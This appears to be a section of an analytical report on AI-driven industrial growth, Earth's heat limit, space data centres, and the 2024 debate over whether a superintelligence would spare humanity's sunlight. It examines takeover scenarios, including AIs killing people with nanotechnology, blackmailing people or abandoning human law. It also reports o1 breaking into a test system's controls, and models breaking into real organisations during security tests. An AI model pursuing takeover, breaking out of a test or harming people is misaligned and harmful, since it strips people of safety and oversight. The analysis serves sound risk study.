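Cooling is the best-known technical problem. In Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026), Ariel Ekblaw of the company Rendezvous Robotics compares servers in orbit to "little volcanoes". With no air to carry heat away, a satellite has to pump it to large panels that radiate it as infrared light, just as the Earth itself does. The heat a panel sheds is

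*P* = 2εσ*T*⁴ − *P*ₐ

watts per square metre. The 2 is for the panel's two faces, ε (about 0.92) measures how well its paint radiates compared with a perfectly black surface, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, *T* is the panel's temperature in kelvins, and *P*ₐ is the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. At 20 °C a panel emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137, so it sheds 633. At 40 °C it sheds 866, and at 80 °C nearly 1,500.

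A data centre in space that used a billion watts, about as much as a large power station produces, would need some 1.6 square kilometres of radiator panels at 20 °C. That area is manageable, but the panels might be too heavy to launch. Radiators like those on the International Space Station, which shed 13 watts per kilogram, would weigh about 77,000 tonnes and fill more than 500 Starships. Forethought thinks that thin carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 watts per kilogram or more, so fewer than 40 launches would be enough. It concludes that cooling would add only 2–5% to the total cost. NASA has tested lighter radiators on the ground, but nobody has flown one that sheds this much heat per kilogram.

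Repairs are a harder problem. Forethought assumes that about 9% of the chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, so a satellite loses 38% of its computing power in five years. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, *Will we really put data centers in space*, thought even this was optimistic, because failures could be more common in space. Another reader, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, thought there was less than a 5% chance that launch costs would fall to $100 a kilogram by 2032.

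Forethought expects orbit to hold little of the world's computing power before 2030. If AI does not transform the economy, it considers it credible that orbit could receive much or even most of the new capacity during the 2030s. Its fastest scenario puts 100 billion watts of computing, equal to about half a percent of the world's present energy use, in orbit by the end of 2030, which would require more than 10,000 launches. The plans show that companies are willing to spend money on computing in space, but they provide almost no evidence about whether mines, chip factories and robot factories could operate there.

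Low orbits would not completely solve the heat problem either. In Forethought's radiator calculation, the Earth takes up about a quarter of a panel's view, so roughly a quarter of its heat would travel towards the Earth. An industry that stayed in such orbits could grow only about four times as large as one on the ground, or two more doublings, before it heated the planet as much. It could reduce this heating by turning its panels edge-on to the Earth or moving further out.

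### Whether space could overtake the ground in time

To take over from industry on the ground, an industry in space would have to make its own equipment from material on the Moon, asteroids or Mercury. It would also start far behind. Suppose an AI set up a self-copying factory in space with a billion watts of power, while industry on the ground started at the world's present energy use, and both doubled every year. When the ground industry reached the heat limit after nine years, the space industry would have about 600 billion watts, or 3% of what humans use now. To catch up by then, it would have to double two and a half times as often. Regular launches from Earth would help, but they would have to be very large.

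An industry could keep growing both on the ground and in space. It would have to leave the ground eventually, since it would run out of land and then sea for solar panels, and its machines would become hard to cool. But those pressures would become strong only after the climate had become dangerous for people. Moving in time to save people would require a deliberate decision to stop growing on the ground.

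### How much time boiling the oceans would save

How much an AI would gain by continuing to grow on an overheated Earth depends on how much sooner it would then have a large industry in space. In the LessWrong exchange about "boiling the oceans", one participant estimated that doing so would save at most several years, and possibly only days or hours. Their median guess was several days, but they also thought a few months was plausible.

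A simple calculation shows what these numbers require. About four doublings lie between the heat limit, at 24 watts per square metre, and an average temperature of 100 °C, at 430. An industry that continued through them could send 16 times as much equipment into space as one that stopped at 24 watts. Equipment in space would need four doublings of its own to grow by the same factor, so the time saved is roughly

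4 × (*T*ₛ − *T*ₑ)

where *T*ₛ is the doubling time in space and *T*ₑ the doubling time on Earth. If industry grows as fast in space as on Earth, overheating the planet saves no time at all.

Suppose industry on Earth doubles every two weeks, close to Binder's limit. If industry in space doubles every month, the AI saves about two months by growing on Earth instead. If industry in space doubles every six months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, the AI saves nearly two years. For the saving to be only several days, the two doubling times must differ by about a day, so factories in space would have to multiply almost as fast as those on Earth by the time industry reached the heat limit.

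That might be true of a superintelligence with mature technology, but not of an industry that still needed chips and robots made on the Earth. It could grow in space only as fast as the Earth supplied them, and ending its expansion on the ground could delay it by far more than a few years.

The same participant gave three reasons for expecting the oceans to survive. First, saving so little time would matter only to an AI in a conflict or one with very large ambitions and little patience. Second, humans would object, and their wishes would probably carry some weight even after an AI takeover. Third, by the time anyone could boil the oceans, better ways of negotiating and making binding commitments would probably have ended serious conflict. The second reason doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care what humans want, and the third fails if rival AIs reach the heat limit before they can trust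 one another.

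## The 2024 argument that a superintelligence would not spare the sunlight

Once an AI could collect most of the Sun's output, the light that reaches the Earth would be one part in 2.2 billion of its supply. Many people find it hard to believe that an AI would not leave humans so small a share. In September 2024, Yudkowsky argued in a long Twitter thread that the smallness of the share protects nobody unless the AI wants to leave it to them. The institute where he works put a copy on its website on 23 September, and the thread started a long argument on LessWrong about charity, trade and war.

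### The post that Yudkowsky answered

Yudkowsky aimed the thread at "e/accs", short for effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. He says they commonly claim that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is big. He was replying to one such post, but the copies of his thread leave it out and don't name its writer. By his account, the writer thought nobody could make a superintelligence care about people, and expected people to be safe purely because there is so much to take elsewhere.

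The thread grew out of an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) collected in his newsletter *AI #83: The Mask Comes Off*. The Twitter user kas.eth had argued that Yudkowsky's fears depend on assuming either that a single AI gets far enough ahead to take over the world, or that many AIs coordinate so well that they act as one. Yudkowsky replied that he needs neither assumption. He argued that if factories release more heat than the Earth can radiate, people die whether one superintelligence runs the factories or twenty do. Two competing superintelligences would also have no more reason than one to let sunlight through. In his view, humans survive only if at least one superintelligence cares about human life.

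He is right about heat, which warms the planet by the same amount no matter who releases it. Competition between AIs might even make the sunlight harder to preserve, because if one AI left a gap in its solar collectors to let light reach Earth, another could fill it.

Yudkowsky then turned to the size of the solar system. He pointed out that Bill Gates, despite his enormous fortune, won't hand a million dollars to whoever asks for it. In the full thread, he replaced Gates with Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury goods group LVMH, and calculated the exact sum.

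### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave the Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault had about $170 billion, and $77.18 is the same fraction of that fortune as the Earth's share is of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault would in practice refuse the request.

The $77 figure covers only the light, and it assumes that the AI recovers the rays that would pass through the gap and miss the Earth. If the swarm had a single layer of collectors, the equivalent for Arnault of an opening wide enough for full sunlight would be about $2.3 million. If the AI kept the swarm's heat off the Earth by building a smaller swarm, the equivalent would be around $158 billion. One reader pointed out that the figure also errs in the other direction, because an AI could eventually draw on the rest of the reachable universe as well as the Sun, which would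 make the Earth's share smaller by a factor of something like 10²⁰.

These corrections don't affect the claim Yudkowsky later said he was making. Many people had answered the thread with other reasons for hope, such as that superintelligences would love humans like parents. He replied that he was refuting one bad argument, that an AI would spare Earth's sunlight because it is such a small share of the total. An AI that leaves a hole in its swarm has slightly less energy for everything else it wants. Letting sunlight reach Earth gives it no reason to leave the hole unless it has some fondness for something that lives there and needs the light. Similarly, Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but his wealth does very little to explain why he would want one.

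He adds that if an AI did want to keep people alive, it wouldn't need a large solar power system, since all human bodies together use only about five millionths of the power in the Earth's sunlight.

The claim is hard to dispute if it covers only superintelligences that don't care about people. One of the sharper critics in the LessWrong thread called it obvious that these wouldn't spare people any sunlight. But the title, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, refers to superintelligences in general. Several readers objected because they expected AIs to spare people for reasons unrelated to the size of the solar system. One suggested adding "unaligned" before "superintelligences", which would have matched the argument much better.

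### Whether Arnault is a fair comparison

A commenter under Yudkowsky's thread noted that Arnault has donated eight-figure sums, so anyone who expected such a rich man to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter put his donations at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of his fortune. An AI that gave up the same share of the Sun's output could leave enough sunlight for more than a million planets like the Earth.

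However, Arnault chooses his own causes, and a stranger who asks him for $77 will probably get nothing. According to a reader who saw an earlier version, Yudkowsky first made this point about Gates, who gives to charity for his own purposes but won't give the money to you. He then switched to Arnault because he expected people to be distracted by Gates's philanthropy. He also argues that random generosity would not help. If Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible things than that to spend it on.

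This last argument assumes that humanity is like an item drawn at random from everything an AI might use resources on. But humans have a stronger claim to an AI's attention than a random item does, because they already exist. An AI that controls the solar system has to deal with them somehow, even if only by letting them die, while it never has to consider most other uses of its resources.

The request is also different, because a stranger asks Arnault for something new, whereas people would be asking an AI to let them keep the sunlight they already have. One commenter thought the real Arnault would grant a comparable request. Arnault also has a practical reason to refuse strangers, which the AI lacks. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost him more than $600 billion, over three times what he owns, but the AI would have to spare sunlight for only one planet.

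One reply on Yudkowsky's side disputes this with a story in which people beg a future model called GPT-100 to spare the Earth. GPT-100 answers that humans are only one of its many predecessors, and that if it gives them a planet, all the GPT-99s will want one too, then the GPT-98s and the GPT-97s. It asks why humans deserve one more than the others do, when they failed even to cure cancer. It would rather spend the energy on needy copies of GPT-89. If it needs humans for research, it can simulate them as they were in a year such as 1999, before AI had contaminated them.

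Counting the claimants makes this reply look weaker. A hundred earlier models with an Earth's worth of sunlight each would take less than one part in 20 million of the Sun's output. The loss becomes serious only if every copy of every model has a claim, in which case there might well be billions of claimants. The point about simulations is stronger, because even an AI with some interest in humans might satisfy that interest with far fewer resources than it would take to preserve a planet of living people.

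Some commenters replied that humans are a special predecessor because they invented writing and industry and made AI possible. One asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to hear about it. The question combines gratitude with concern for reputation, and an AI might not have both equally. Humans evolved in families, which helps explain why nearly all of them care about their mothers. An AI would feel something similar about its makers only if its training produced that feeling. Reputation would matter even to an AI that was indifferent to humans, as long as others were in a position to judge it.

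GPT-100 also accuses humans of hypocrisy. It says they drove countless species extinct, never set aside Africa for the remaining wild primates, and kept only scraps of low-value land as national parks, mostly for their own pleasure. A reader replied that national parks probably make up at least as large a share of the Earth's land as the Earth does of the solar system's planetary mass. That is true, since the Earth's share is only about 0.2%. Another reader suggested weighting the land by what it could produce, which would make the parks' share smaller. But some parks lie near big American cities, and others could supply timber and ore, so people do give up something to keep them.

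Jupiter and Saturn hold most of the mass of the solar system's planets, but they are mainly hydrogen and helium. Earth contains about half the rock in the inner planets, so an AI that wanted rock would give up a large share of the most convenient supply by sparing Earth.

Humans can protect national parks without giving up much, but they do so because they like what is in them, so the parks are weak evidence of how an AI that likes nothing on Earth would treat the planet.

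### How comparative advantage works

Some people expect that humans could buy sunlight from an AI that won't give it to them. They often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that make hot dogs and buns. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

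| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to get 30 of each without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Time to get 30 of each with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its lead is larger for buns. In the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes, and trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off.

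In the example, two buns trade for one hot dog. Freedonia spends 25 hours making 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, which leaves each country with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted. Compared with making everything itself, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

The result depends only on the ratios. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both jobs, the same range of prices would still suit both sides, and Sylvania could save just as many hours. The law therefore reassures some people about AI, because it implies that humans will always be relatively less bad at something, however productive the machines become.

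Mowshowitz seems to miss this when he discusses a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let AIs make contracts and own property. He objects that trade could keep the peace only if humans retained important comparative advantages in products that AIs want. But humans would have a comparative advantage in something almost by definition. He is presumably worried about whether that advantage would be worth enough, which the law of comparative advantage doesn't settle.

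### Why trade might not pay enough to live on

Suppose each Sylvanian needs ten hot dogs and ten buns a day to survive. A Sylvanian who makes both must work 16 hours and 40 minutes a day. One who makes only hot dogs and swaps some for buns at Freedonia's price must work 15 hours. Trade saves time, as Ricardo said it would, but a Sylvanian who can work only 12 hours a day starves with or without it.

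Yudkowsky says the arithmetic oversimplifies by assuming that everyone's labour goes on existing. Workers need food and somewhere to live. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, and they presumably kept a comparative advantage, in Ricardo's sense, in some kind of work. But that work was often worth less than their hay, so owners sent them to the glue factory.

The law of comparative advantage also doesn't address whether a country would gain more by taking what its neighbour has than by trading. Freedonia gains one hour from trade. Seizing Sylvania's fields would be more profitable if it saved two hours, but the example doesn't include fields. Yudkowsky's historical case is the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the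 land was.

People can lose their land without violence. A commenter imagined farmers who can't pay their rent because mechanised cotton plantations outbid them, and the same could happen with solar panels. The world has roughly 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. Panels on that area would deliver about 70 kilowatts of electricity, while a human body runs on a tenth of a kilowatt. To keep the land in an open auction, the person who lives off it would have to earn more than those 70 kilowatts are worth to a machine economy.

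Buying all the sunlight that the Earth now gets would be harder still. Divided among eight billion people, it comes to more than 20 megawatts each. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would enjoy the cookie enormously, he won't pay $77 if he can buy another for less. An AI would likewise compare what people offered for the sunlight with what it could make with that sunlight.

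People could get by on much less than all of the Earth's sunlight, particularly if they grew their food under lamps. They might also not need wages. A tenant loses the land when someone else bids more, but an owner can refuse to sell, or can lease out part of it and live on the rent. If humans kept their property through the transition to an AI economy, many could live off it without working. Peaceful competition would most threaten the billions who own little, unless governments taxed the machines on their behalf.

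Property rights would not cover everything people need, though, because landowners don't own sunlight that has not yet arrived or the Earth's capacity to shed heat. An AI could respect every property right and still ruin the climate from its own land, or collect the sunlight a hundred million kilometres from Earth. To prevent that, the law would have to protect the climate and sunlight as well as land.

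### Barnett's case that force has costs

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, made the most sustained case for trade in the comments under Yudkowsky's thread. He complained that Yudkowsky attacks a naive version of the argument, and that the serious version is about whether a superintelligence gains more by fighting than by trading. Workers routinely earn far more than $77 from billionaires. The United States trades with countries that have hardly any armed forces and doesn't invade them. Barnett says that social scientists mostly explain this by the high cost of war, not by generosity.

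His case against an AI taking humans apart for their atoms has five steps:

1. People fight very hard against anyone who wants to take them apart.
2. The AI therefore has to overcome its victims and whatever laws and norms protect them. It also becomes known as an agent that preys on others, which makes other agents, including other AIs, distrust it.
3. The gain is small, because ordinary raw materials are nearly perfect substitutes for human atoms.
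4. A rational agent acts when the gain exceeds the cost. A small cost is not enough if the gain is smaller.
5. So it is at least not obvious that even a very powerful AI would do it.

The fourth step is a useful correction to much of the debate, in which people often treat the matter as settled once they have argued that a superintelligence could easily kill everyone. Barnett answers that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no good reason to.

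Barnett's argument doesn't depend on the AI being kind. He describes a man who cares only about himself but obeys the law, because otherwise he would lose trading partners and allies and might go to prison. From the outside, this man looks much like any decent citizen. Barnett expects AIs to begin inside existing systems of law and property, where they could get rich without overthrowing them. Later, they would enforce the laws themselves and restrain one another.

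The third step holds for human bodies, which are nearly worthless as fuel or material, but not for people's surroundings. Preserving farmland and a livable climate would limit the next few doublings of an industry that has not yet left the Earth. Costa Rica would be a better comparison if its people lived on most of the land that American industry wanted to build on.

As the industry moves into space, the gain from taking Earth's sunlight shrinks relative to what the AI already has. Barnett's argument is strongest once a swarm surrounds the Sun, since even a slight loss of trust could then harm the AI more than Earth's sunlight would help it. But that sunlight would still supply thousands of times the energy humanity uses today and would keep coming for billions of years, while the AI would have to overcome human resistance only once.

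### Whether advanced technology makes force free

Barnett's opponents replied that there would be no fight against a superintelligence. In their scenario, the AI secretly develops nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule) and uses it to kill everyone before anybody can respond. The AI would lose almost nothing by attacking, so almost any gain would outweigh the loss. They also assume that no other AI both cares about humans and is worth trading with.

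Barnett accepted that if killing people had no downside at all, even a tiny gain would be a reason to do it, but he doubted that there would ever be none. He also expected nanotechnology to develop gradually and spread widely, so people would have defences by the time anyone could attempt such an attack. By then, some people might have moved their minds onto computers, where a virus could not infect them.

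One opponent objected that he was assuming gradual progress without a theory to support it. Nobody knows how much more capable an AI will become with ten times the investment, and some abilities have appeared suddenly. By this commenter's rough estimate, successive GPT models went from being competent in about ten fields to a thousand, and then to only slightly more than that. If a jump put one system far ahead of all the others, it might not need nanotechnology, because it could manipulate or blackmail people instead.

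This uncertainty supports preparing for a sudden jump, as the opponent urged, but it doesn't show that a jump is likely. Both sides were comparing the losses from using force with the gains from it. Both quantities might be tiny, and neither side had an estimate of either.

The damage to an AI's reputation is harder to prevent with better weapons. It depends on whether anyone whose opinion matters is watching, and on what they infer. Other AIs might conclude that an AI that destroyed humans could turn on them next. Or they might conclude that it attacks only the helpless and is still reliable to deal with, just as people who mistreat livestock can be reliable business partners.

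A related exchange concerned a world that has already become peaceful and rich. One commenter supposed that AIs produce everything while humans live on investments or taxes. The AIs would all be better off if they agreed to stop paying, and the commenter thought superintelligences would find it easy to agree. Barnett gave several reasons for doubt:

- AIs will differ widely in ability, because running a very intelligent one costs more than simple tasks are worth. No natural line would then separate productive AIs from unproductive humans.
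- An AI that helps to rob one group sets a precedent that others could use against it.
- Quadrillions of AIs might find it difficult to act together.
- Humans may eventually be able to enhance their own intelligence.

The commenter answered that AIs which had learned to align or control weaker AIs would form large groups with a single purpose, and that once technology stopped changing, they could foresee whether a precedent would ever hurt them. The second point is less convincing, because an AI that could foresee everything else might still be unable to foresee what its equals would do.

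Barnett also thought humans might go on earning money in a machine economy. Amish craftspeople, for example, live partly by selling novelty goods to customers who have no particular concern for the Amish. In an economy that used all the Sun's light, humans would need to earn only about one two-billionth of all spending to pay for the Earth's sunlight. But they could earn it only if some AIs wanted what humans make.

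In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says of property law that superintelligences might obey a human legal system for a while, then wonder why they are doing so, and stop. Barnett suggests a possible reason to continue, since they need some legal system to deal with one another. It is much less certain that this system would still include humans.

### Whether some AI would take all the sunlight

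The dispute assumes that some AI wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky recognises this and asks why every superintelligence couldn't use only a few gigawatts.

Yudkowsky's first answer is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. An easygoing AI that can't solve hard problems earns less than one that can. If OpenAI stopped anyway, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would continue. Some people stop working after their first million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. Yudkowsky doesn't see how AI development would naturally make every superintelligence easygoing, and he thinks only an international treaty against building them would solve the problem.

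Competition pushes companies towards AIs that persist with difficult tasks, but less clearly towards AIs that want unlimited resources. A commenter argued that businesses would rather buy an AI that explains why a goal is out of reach than one that pursues it through an elaborate and alarming scheme. The most profitable AI might therefore be more restrained than the most capable one.

As evidence, Yudkowsky cited in 2024 a hacking exercise given to OpenAI's model o1, in which the target failed to start. The model broke into the test system's controls and restarted the target in a way that revealed the answer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. These break-ins show that such persistence can affect systems outside a test, but not that persistent models would also seek unlimited resources.

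His more technical answer concerns satisficers, agents that settle for good enough. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected result, by its own measure, passes some threshold, while a maximiser picks the plan with the best expected result. Building a maximiser to do the work would often pass that threshold, so a lazy AI might build one or rewrite itself to become one. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a very lazy person who can create hard-working genies.

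This shows only that a satisficer could produce a maximiser. Doing very little would also meet the threshold, so the outcome depends largely on how the AI chooses among acceptable plans. The danger is that even if a satisficer repeatedly declines to build a maximiser, building one just once might be irreversible, because the maximiser would have no reason to go back to satisficing.

Yudkowsky also thinks limits make a goal more complicated, so training is less likely to produce a limited goal by accident. If training leaves an AI with a hundred uncontrolled desires, at least one probably has no limit in space, time or effort. More energy would always help satisfy that desire a little further, which is enough to make the AI want a complete Dyson sphere. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a guess about which goals are simple for a neural network to learn.

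His example of a relentless machine is Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. It has no passion for the game, but it fights for every pawn because pawns usually help it win. He says a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain would be possible but more complicated. A commenter sketched a version that needs one extra rule, under which the program gives up a pawn whenever its lead is enormous and would remain so afterwards.

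Other programs ease off when they are winning, even without an extra rule. HexHex plays Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Its developers trained it only to maximise its chance of winning, and it often takes more moves than necessary to finish a game it is certain to win. When they penalised long wins, the penalty either had no effect or made the program play worse. The professional Go player Michael Redmond noticed a similar pattern in DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which often loses points carelessly near the end of a game. It may lead by 2.5 points with 20 moves left and win by half a point. Programs trained to win by as many points as possible reportedly play much more aggressively.

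Whether a game-playing program keeps seeking gains after victory is certain depends on its goal. A Go program designed only to win has no reason to seek extra points at that stage, while one designed to maximise its score still does. Yudkowsky's claim that tenacity is the simpler design is true of Stockfish but not of game-playing programs in general.

Success is much harder to be certain of outside a board game, and relaxing can go wrong even in Go. Researchers beat KataGo, another very strong program, by steering it into positions where it passed because it expected to win, then lost on a quirk of the scoring rules. An AI with a modest goal, such as guarding a single object forever, might reason that more energy and more factories would make success slightly more certain, and so it could want all the sunlight. But if the Earth's share improved its odds so little, even a slight risk of conflict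 from taking it could be a reason to leave it alone.

The sunlight would be in danger if even one AI with an unlimited goal gained control of enough industry. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people. Not everyone picks up a $20 bill in the street, but somebody will pick up a free billion dollars. Many people who seem unambitious have never had the chance to act on a great ambition, so their modesty is weak evidence of what they would do with a universe. More restrained AIs could stop an ambitious one if they were already powerful, but they would need their own reason to defend the Earth's sunlight.

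## What sparing humanity would cost in delay

Both sides in the argument over Arnault's $77 treated the sunlight that falls on the Earth as what an AI would give up by sparing humanity. That sunlight is only part of the cost of sparing, which is the share of its eventual resources that an AI gives up by keeping humans alive. Another part is the delay cost, which comes from expanding more slowly. An AI that wants people to live has to restrain its industry while that industry is still on the Earth, which delays everything it does later.

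Christiano ranked climate damage above the Dyson sphere in his 2023 reply to Soares, and also found it more plausible. Any AI that grows as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat in the process, whether or not it ever builds a Dyson swarm.

The two losses would also come at different times. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that humans who succeed in aligning an AI could later run simulations that reward other AIs for sparing people. In a 2024 exchange about the proposal on LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, noted that an AI could put off killing people until it could check whether such a deal was worthwhile. If it wasn't, the AI could kill them then and never give up any sunlight, though it would still have had to keep them alive during its early growth. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt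 replied that most of the expected loss comes in that early period. Shlegeris agreed, but added that people often cite the sunlight, which the AI doesn't have to give up until late.

An AI can therefore put off deciding about sunlight until it has built much of a swarm, but it has to decide about heat within its first ten doublings, when it knows less and may not yet be secure. Greenblatt noted elsewhere in the discussion that an AI would have to give up the most to spare humanity during a takeover and just after it, when it might not yet be good enough at prediction to tell whether anyone would reward it.

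### How delay turns into lost galaxies

The longer an AI waits, the fewer resources it can reach, because the universe is expanding. Gravity holds our own small group of galaxies together, but the space between it and other groups is stretching faster and faster. A light signal sent today can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light-years, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Space Telescope's deepest images are already beyond its boundary, which cosmologists call the event horizon, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), so nothing we send now will ever reach them.

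Measured in today's distances, the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. At his rate, other delays cost the following:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
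|---|---|
| One hour | 1 part in 44 trillion |
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| Ten years | 1 part in 500 million |
| One million years | 1 part in 5,000 |

If Arnault lost the same share of his fortune, a month's delay would cost him about $2.80 and a year's about $34.

The share of reachable galaxies lost to a year's delay hardly depends on how fast the AI's probes travel. A probe at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far as light can, so it has a thousandth as many galaxies within range, but a year's delay removes almost the same fraction of those galaxies. Ord finds that this holds for any speed above about 2% of the speed of light. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but this loss is even smaller. The Sun, for example, uses about one part in 70 billion of its hydrogen each year.

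Ord estimates the starlight of the whole affectable universe at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts one part in 2 × 10²⁹. An AI that could reach every galaxy in that region would lose no more by giving up the Earth's sunlight than by waiting for less than a trillionth of a second.

Ord concludes that a civilisation has no need to hurry. In *The precipice* (2020), he says that the relative loss is what matters. His 2021 paper adds that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of surviving until launch by as much. The same reasoning applies to an AI. If it needed several years of research to design good probes, slower industrial growth in those years might not delay the launch.

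Relative loss is the right measure when a planner weighs speed against safety, because both change the value of the whole future by some fraction. It is less obviously right when an AI weighs galaxies against people. A month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or perhaps a hundred billion stars, which is more than ten for every person alive. An AI that values every additional star equally would spare people only if it valued them more than those stars. The billions of galaxies left over would matter only to an AI that would devote some small fraction of whatever it has to people, or that values additional stars less once it has plenty.

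The figures also assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord uses this model but warns that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the acceleration ended for good, there would be no event horizon, and the AI would not permanently lose galaxies by waiting.

Some AIs might not care about distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut each group or cluster of galaxies off from all the others, so the parts of a civilisation spread over many of them would permanently lose contact. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about why alien civilisations might be dormant, a civilisation that values only what stays connected would gain little beyond the largest cluster it could hold together. If our own group of about 55 galaxies were enough for an AI, it would lose little more from a year's delay than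 the fuel that the stars burned in that year.

### What Christiano and Greenblatt estimate

Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by something closer to a month than a year. He said the exact figure was complicated because it depends on how growth unfolds once AI takes off. If growth is extremely fast, as is commonly believed at Soares's institute, he thought the delay would be hours or days. He estimated the total gain from killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of the AI's resources. At Ord's rate, this range corresponds to delays between five years and two days, so his two guesses are consistent.

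Greenblatt gave similar numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025). He expects that keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this delay would be the largest part of what the AIs gave up in resources, and would amount to well under a billionth of what they will eventually control. A full year's delay would lose them a fifth of a billionth.

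Neither of them shows how he arrived at a month. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The formula for the time saved by overheating the planet gave two months when industry in space doubled every month, and nearly two years when it doubled every six months. Delays of that length would mean losing one part in 30 billion and about one part in 2.5 billion, respectively. If factories in space needed chips from the Earth for a long time, the delay could be a decade or more, but a decade would still mean losing only one part in 500 million.

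Matolcsi's estimate of the loss is much more robust than his estimate of the delay. He would be surprised if the delay exceeded a year, and says the loss from a year's delay would be at most one part in 100 million. That limit is 50 times the annual loss implied by Ord's rate, so it would still hold if the delay lasted 50 years.

One objection in the same discussion was that keeping the Earth habitable would constrain everything else the AI does, and that such constraints quickly make sparing humanity a bad bargain. This could be true for an industry that has to plan each mine and power station around people, and the objection is stronger for the first few years, when nearly all of the industry is still on the Earth. But the constraint mainly affects the Earth and its surroundings, so few of the industry's decisions would involve people once most of it is elsewhere.

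### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

An AI that wanted to use as few resources as possible to spare humanity would not have to preserve the Earth. Greenblatt thinks that keeping the planet livable would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, that keeping people alive in shelters would take less than that, and that keeping them only as uploads would take the least. Uploads, which nobody knows how to make, are minds run on computers from scans of people's brains. Greenblatt suggests that they would take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, possibly less. A trillionth is equivalent to a delay of about two days.

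An AI that wanted only very slightly to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy every ecosystem while people lived on in a shelter. A human body runs on 100 watts, and crops might turn 1% of the electricity that lights them into food, so each person would need roughly 10 kilowatts. Eight billion people would need about four times the world's present energy use. An industry at the heat limit would use about 600 times as much energy as the world does now, so growing the food would take less than 1% of its power.

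The industry would keep doubling while the shelters stayed the same size, so the cost would amount to a single setback. If the shelters take a share *f* of an industry whose doubling time is *T*, they delay it by

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))

If the industry doubled every year, giving up 1% of it would delay growth by about five days. If buildings and cooling raised the share to 10%, the delay would be eight weeks. That might be longer than the delay needed to keep the Earth livable if industry could grow almost as fast in space as on the ground. Greenblatt's ranking is probably right for an AI that finds it hard to leave the Earth, but building shelters for everyone would not always cause less delay than keeping the Earth livable.

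Sheltering a million people would cause about one eight-thousandth of the delay that sheltering everyone would. The human species would survive, but nearly everyone alive today would die. An AI that cared about humanity in general could be satisfied with that outcome.

People dispute whether uploading counts as survival. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt counts an uploaded person as alive if they consented or would accept it on reflection, and as dead if they would not, including because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. He also counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without their consent, for example by rewiring their brain to approve of the AI. In the 2024 exchange, he said that the cost would presumably fall a great deal if the AI killed everyone physically and scanned their brains, but that people obviously don't want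 this.

Soares has a stricter standard for what counts as sparing humanity. He thinks it plausible that an AI would save brain scans and sell them to aliens, who might then bring the people back. But he groups such rescues with the afterlives people have always hoped for, and says he should still be able to warn people that they will die. He also doesn't count an improved imitation of humanity, built to suit the AI's tastes, as sparing us.

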